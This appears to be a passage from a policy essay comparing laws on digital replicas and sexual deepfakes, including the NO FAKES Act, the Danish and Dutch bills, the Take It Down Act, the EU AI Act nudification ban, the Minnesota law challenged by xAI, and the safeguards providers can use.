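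Congress could settle the matter with the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. Denmark and the Netherlands have comparable proposals. The US exceptions and term of protection in the table come from the version of the bill introduced in 2025.

| | NO FAKES Act | Danish bill | Dutch proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs consent | Realistic replicas of a person's voice or visual likeness | Sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics | Making or sharing a deepfake of a person |
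| Term after death | Up to 70 years, if the heirs keep using the right | 50 years | 70 years |
| Main exceptions | News, documentary, commentary, satire and parody | Satire, parody and social criticism, except for seriously harmful misinformation | Existing limits in Dutch law; films and sound recordings made with consent |
| Latest step | Senate committee approved it in June 2026; one senator blocked it in September | Minister introduced it in October 2026 | Cabinet said in September 2025 that existing law was enough |

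The US Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). The bill would require platforms to remove replicas that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* notes that a few senators had raised free-speech concerns, which they expected to resolve before a full vote. Marsha Blackburn, a co-sponsor, brought the bill to the Senate floor on 30 September, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

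Denmark's plan has been delayed several times. *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) gave the draft's start date as 31 March 2026, but in January 2026 the European Parliament's research service gave it as July (EPRS, 2026). The European Commission commented on the draft in February, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026). Stampe introduced the bill on 8 October and hopes that it will take effect at the new year, B.T. reports. The bill would give performers a right over imitations of their performances, and everyone, including foreigners, a right over imitations of their physical characteristics.

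The Dutch proposal comes from Rosemarijn Dral, a member of parliament, rather than from the government. Portante D'Alessandro, in *Modern problems (do not) require modern solutions*, compares it with the Danish draft and finds its rules on licensing and inheritance more detailed. The Dutch proposal also applies to creating a deepfake as well as sharing one, so someone who makes a replica and keeps it private would infringe the Dutch right but not the Danish one. This is closer to the philosopher Kirkpatrick's view that the wrong is complete once the image exists.

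The Dutch text is narrower in another respect, because it borrows the EU AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which requires content to falsely appear authentic or truthful. A clearly labelled replica might therefore fall outside it, even if the person shown never consented. Denmark's draft requires only that the imitation be realistic. All three proposals concern faces, voices and performances, so they probably wouldn't cover a text-only chatbot that uses someone's name and manner. They could cover Meta's celebrity bots, mainly because of the bots' pictures.

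The case for such a right starts from a gap in copyright. Portante D'Alessandro explains that the photographer may own the source picture, and the maker of a deepfake may own the result if they made enough creative choices, but the person shown generally owns neither. A right over the replica would let that person act without proving lost income, damaged reputation or a deceived audience. In Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026), Blackburn argues that students and other ordinary people need this protection as well as artists.

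The right would also simplify complaints in Europe. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user who reports content has to explain precisely why it is illegal. EPRS describes the Danish draft as a legal basis for such reports. With that right, Taylor-Robinson could have reported that the videos imitated him without his consent, without having to show that the supplements don't work.

### Objections and replies

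Many critics share the goal but object to using copyright law to achieve it. The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called the two European bills the right idea in the wrong legal framework. A parliamentary question to the Danish minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) concerns the apparent paradox of a bill that uses copyright, which traditionally helps people share creative work through licences and payment, to stop sharing. Portante D'Alessandro says that privacy, data protection and criminal law already cover much of the harm, and would prefer that countries cooperate to remove harmful content quickly and permanently.

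Mathiasen, Stilhoff and Bay (2025), in *Deepfakes*, reply that putting a right in the Copyright Act does not make it a copyright. They are correct about the legal form, since the Danish right requires no creative work. In practice, though, judges and lawyers may still interpret the right as they would in a licensing dispute. The property label has a clear use in the United States, where it may keep Section 230 from blocking a claim, but European legislators have less reason to adopt it.

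The second objection is that a right meant to give people control over their replicas could give companies a way to buy that control. If people can license their replica, an employer or studio can make a licence a condition of the job, and an unknown actor will find it much harder to refuse than Cranston would.

Drafters have partly addressed the risk that performers will sign away the right to their likeness. Under the Dutch proposal, someone who grants an exclusive licence could still object to deepfakes that harm their honour or reputation. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act would let living people license the right but not sell it, and would limit an adult's licence to ten years. These rules would prevent a lifelong transfer, but they would do less for a dancer, whose career may last only ten years, and they do not ensure a fair price. Without such a right, however, performers depend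 on contracts and varying state laws, as Lehrman and Sage did.

Parody is harder to deal with because realistic imitation is often the point of a satirical video, and the politician it mocks will seldom consent. All three proposals leave some room for satire, so none relies on consent alone. The Danish proposal raises a difficulty because it withdraws protection from satire that amounts to seriously harmful misinformation. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* records the concern of Justitia, a Danish think tank, that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation" and that the clause could create uncertainty for satire and criticism of those in power.

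Stampe replies that the courts will decide whether something is satire or only uses satire as an excuse, though she concedes that the line will be difficult to draw. Goodyear is more optimistic about American courts, because they have already built free-speech limits into the right of publicity. But courts rule only on the cases brought to them, and platforms have to decide first, often within days. A platform risks a penalty for leaving an illegal replica online, but seldom for removing a legal joke. Clear exceptions would help only if users also have a quick way to appeal when a platform removes their videos.

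The Danish right also applies only within national borders, as Denmark's culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, acknowledged, so a video that a platform removes in Denmark may remain visible elsewhere. The plan announced in 2025 included no fines or prison for people who share a replica, though victims might get compensation, according to The Star's *Denmark seeks to make it illegal to spread deepfake images* (2025). Regulators can instead fine platforms that ignore reports of illegal content.

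## Laws and safeguards against sexual deepfakes

The Danish bill and the NO FAKES Act would give people a right that they must enforce themselves. Laws aimed specifically at sexual deepfakes instead put duties on whoever makes or shares the image, the platform that hosts it, or the company behind the tool. American states have mostly targeted the individuals who make or share the images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies that support this abuse into 11 categories, from training data and search engines to payment processors, and compares 63 state laws against them. Only five of the laws explicitly dealt with technology companies.

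### The maker

| | England and Wales | South Korea | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult | A crime since January 2024 | A crime since 2020 | A crime since May 2025 |
| Making one and keeping it private | A crime since February 2026 | A crime since October 2024 | Not a crime |
| Main test | No consent, and no reasonable belief in it | Against the person's will | No consent, and harm that the publisher intended or caused |

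Under a 2015 offence in England and Wales, prosecutors had to prove that whoever shared a private sexual image meant to cause distress, so someone who did it for money or to amuse friends had a defence. Now lack of consent is enough, and a motive such as humiliation or sexual gratification only raises the possible sentence. This is the better test because the person shown suffers the same exposure whatever the sender's motive.

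The US Take It Down Act falls between the two approaches. It applies to realistic fakes of adults only if the publisher intended harm or the publication caused it. Because psychological harm counts, this requirement is easier to meet than a pure motive test, but a victim may still have to describe her distress to a court.

Until 2024, South Korea punished people for making sexual deepfakes only if they planned to distribute them. Making one now carries up to seven years in prison regardless of intent to distribute, and possessing or watching one carries up to three. In England and Wales, asking someone else to make a sexual deepfake is also a crime, so the law covers people who request them on forums.

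A case from Minnesota shows why it matters whether making the image is a crime. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), three women told a legislative committee in February 2026 that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. He had taken one woman's family photograph from her private Facebook account. Another woman missed two months of work and went into debt. If making the images is a crime, the files on such a man's computer can be enough, and prosecutors don't have to prove that he passed the images on, as they would under a law against sharing.

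However, police seldom learn of a file that nobody shares, and more than half of victims cannot identify the perpetrator, according to testimony in the Minnesota memorandum. Many makers are children. South Korean police caught 682 suspects over sexual deepfakes in 2024, 548 of them teenagers. The first conviction under the American law came in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty.

The DEFIANCE Act would let American victims sue without waiting for a prosecutor. They could claim $150,000 from someone who shared a sexual deepfake of them or made one to share, and $250,000 if the case involved stalking, harassment or assault. This would help most when the victim knows the maker and the maker can pay. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in January 2026 and sent it to the House, which had let an earlier version lapse without a vote. Ding and colleagues still count the Take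 It Down Act as the only federal law on AI-made intimate images.

### The platform

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove non-consensual intimate images on request.

1. The person shown, or someone acting for them, writes to the platform. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a short statement that they believe in good faith that they did not consent to its publication.
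2. The platform has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the picture. It also has to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies from its own service.
3. If the platform does not remove the picture in that time, the person can report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.
4. The FTC can investigate and seek civil penalties. The Act does not let the victim sue the platform.

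The FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites by 20 May, a day after the duty took effect. In September it published guidance for victims, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Neither step penalises anyone, so they give little evidence of how the agency would deal with a site that refuses to comply.

The duty doesn't cover email, and a platform need not look for copies on other sites. If someone crops the picture or posts it elsewhere, the victim has to report it again. The British government wants one report to be enough. Digital Watch describes plans for platforms to remove a flagged image everywhere and block new uploads by comparing digital fingerprints. Internet providers would block sites that refuse to comply.

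Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing sexual deepfakes. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including about one in six of the women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight, all women, had manipulated images live on a site. Others appeared on pages that put a link to a nudification app beside their official portrait, or in leftover search records. The figure of 50 measures exposure to this industry and would greatly overstate the number of members with fakes online. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from domains that no longer existed. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to delete all results for a domain once the authorities seize it.

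**False notices.** The main objection to the American duty to remove reported images is that people will use it to remove lawful speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, both raised this objection before the Act passed. The Act sets no specific penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to contest it. It also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so, as with digital replicas, they have more reason to delete reported material than to keep it.

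Supporters reply that requests must be signed and cover only a narrow class of images. They also argue that delay harms victims more than a mistaken removal harms a speaker, since others can copy a picture within minutes. These points answer part of the objection. A moderator can immediately recognize that a political cartoon has been falsely reported as a nude, but cannot tell whether an adult performer consented to a scene, so performers and news photographers are more exposed to false notices. Congress could protect them by adding an appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests, without lengthening the 48-hour deadline.

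### The tool

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", according to the standard quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). It must come from the person shown and cover that particular image, so a user cannot supply it by ticking a box to confirm that the person agreed.

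The ban applies to a provider whose system is intended to make such images. It also applies if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this. General image generators and chatbots can therefore stay on the market if their safeguards work. A nudification site that claims to serve only consenting people would also need working safeguards.

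The ban also applies to those who use a system for this purpose, but the AI Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes personal, non-professional activity. A case in which a teenager at home uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph therefore falls under national criminal law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky explains, the cap is the lower of the two amounts. A nudification company with a turnover of €1 million would therefore be fined at most €70,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to leave the market would be a bigger threat to the company.

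National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Germany's regulator has received more than 40 new positions for its AI work, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). In *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission announced requests for information to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudification apps from spreading. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so authorities have begun enforcing the ban before its official interpretation is final.

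On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy, Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Testers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the woman without payment, and six showed a full nude for free. The only site that seemed to have gone offline was under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

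The first-day test shows that most operators did not leave voluntarily, but it cannot show whether enforcement will work. The woman in the test picture does not exist, so undressing her image did not necessarily break the ban, and a site could in theory treat photographs of real people differently. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process images or let approved testers use real photographs that people donate for this purpose.

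A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 forbids website operators, app makers and others to let users create a realistic image showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original image did not show. Penalties reach $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July, arguing that the law restricts speech based on its content and is far too broad.

Some people with no sympathy for Grok support xAI's case. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, compares the ban with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 because it applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent, and exempted uses such as journalism and medicine. The new law's definition of "nudify" does not mention consent, so it seems to cover a woman who alters her own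 photograph. The US Justice Department also backed xAI.

Minnesota replies that the law regulates what a tool does, and that providing a tool is conduct rather than speech. The Minnesota Attorney General, borrowing a comparison from an appeal court, says that selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops is not the same as reading the books. The state also says that xAI cannot argue on behalf of users who want nude images, because xAI's own rules forbid such images. It adds that a challenge to the whole law must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

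The state has a strong case about the harm, which xAI accepts. The state's claim that the law ignores content is harder to defend, because the law identifies the forbidden function by what the picture shows. An exception for consent, like the EU's, would address part of xAI's objection with little harm to victims.

No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's ban on "nudification" is constitutional. On 4 September a federal judge left the law in force because the harm to victims outweighed any harm to xAI, which had also waited nearly three months to sue (order quoted in Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). On 2 October an appeal court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Appeals Court Pauses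 Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*).

### What providers can do

A developer can make a model worse at producing sexual images by removing such images from its training data. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce nude men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. A model trained on filtered data can still produce sexual images by combining what it learned from separate harmless ones, and Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still generate child abuse material after filtering.

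The provider can also run one program that looks for requests to undress someone and another that examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The second check matters because users can describe a nude without using any forbidden word. Tests still find failures in these filters.

Finally, providers can mark their output as AI-generated. The EU's AI Act requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and since 2 December this duty has covered systems that were on the market before August. A mark can help a platform detect a fake or an investigator trace it but, like a visible label, it doesn't prevent someone from making the fake.

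All these measures work best when the model runs on the provider's own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the checks and remove the code that adds the mark, and the developer can't withdraw the copy. The effects of filtered training data last longer because they are part of the model itself, but users can reverse them by training the model further on sexual images.

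Köver explains that EU law holds whoever removes a model's safeguards responsible for the altered version. The German group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making developers liable for every conceivable misuse would stifle open research and favour the largest companies. The compromise is fair to developers, but enforcing it depends on finding the person who removed the safeguards, and that person may be anonymous.

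Hosting companies are easier to find. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, also lets users run them in a browser through pages called Spaces. The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics found that only 3% of the Spaces it audited moderated their output. The EU ban is worded broadly enough to cover a hosted page that undresses people, so the article is too pessimistic about it in arguing that bans on apps miss such tools. The concern is reasonable for model files that users download and run themselves.

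### What counts as intimate

In October 2026 the Guardian tested chatbots with requests to remove clothing from photographs of women. The chatbots removed headscarves but refused some requests to remove dresses. A woman who never appears in public without a headscarf may feel as exposed by a picture of her without it as another woman would by a picture of her without her dress.

Most laws define intimacy by a list of body parts. The EU ban requires an image to show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so a picture of a bare head would not qualify. The American takedown duty applies to images of exposed genitals or female nipples, for example, but not to images of a woman in a bikini, so it excludes many of the pictures that Grok posted. Minnesota's list includes the inner thigh, so it covers much more. According to Fortune (2026), xAI objects that this definition includes body parts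 that people routinely show in public.

Australia's Online Safety Act treats an image as intimate if it shows someone without religious or cultural clothing, such as a headscarf, that they consistently wear in public. This definition protects each person's own boundary, but a chatbot can't determine from one photograph what a woman usually wears. A provider could avoid the problem by refusing to remove any head covering from a photograph of a real person. This would also block some harmless edits, such as taking off a ski hat, but that seems a minor loss.

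The 2023 definition of a violation of personal integrity depends on consent to the use of a likeness, so it doesn't have to list specific cases. Criminal law needs a narrower scope, because otherwise every unwanted edit of a holiday photograph could be an offence. Companies are freer to set broad rules, which can protect people whom criminal law doesn't cover.

### Whether closures and bans reduce supply

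Most of the available evidence comes from cases in which users moved to another site after a ban. In 2018, Reddit banned its original deepfake forum, which had over 90,000 subscribers. Many members went to MrDeepFakes, which later had more than 650,000 users. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. Ding and colleagues, who collected these examples, leave the wider effects of such interventions to future research. The examples show that a ban on one site does not eliminate the material, but they do not show how many people gave up instead of moving.

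MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew and the site lost data. This suggests that pressure on suppliers can succeed where complaints about single images do not. Nudification sites also use outside suppliers. An audit that Ding and colleagues cite found that 62 of 85 such sites used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivering content, and 53 let users sign in through Google.

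Traffic figures show no decline before the EU ban. Ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator. The ten sites in the December 2026 audit had more than 38 million in October. The two lists may contain different sites, so the figures do not show that use nearly quadrupled. Visit counts also exclude deepfakes that people make on their own computers. Researchers could measure the effect of the EU ban by tracking the same sites, forums and model archives from before December 2026 onward, and comparing visits from the EU with visits from elsewhere.
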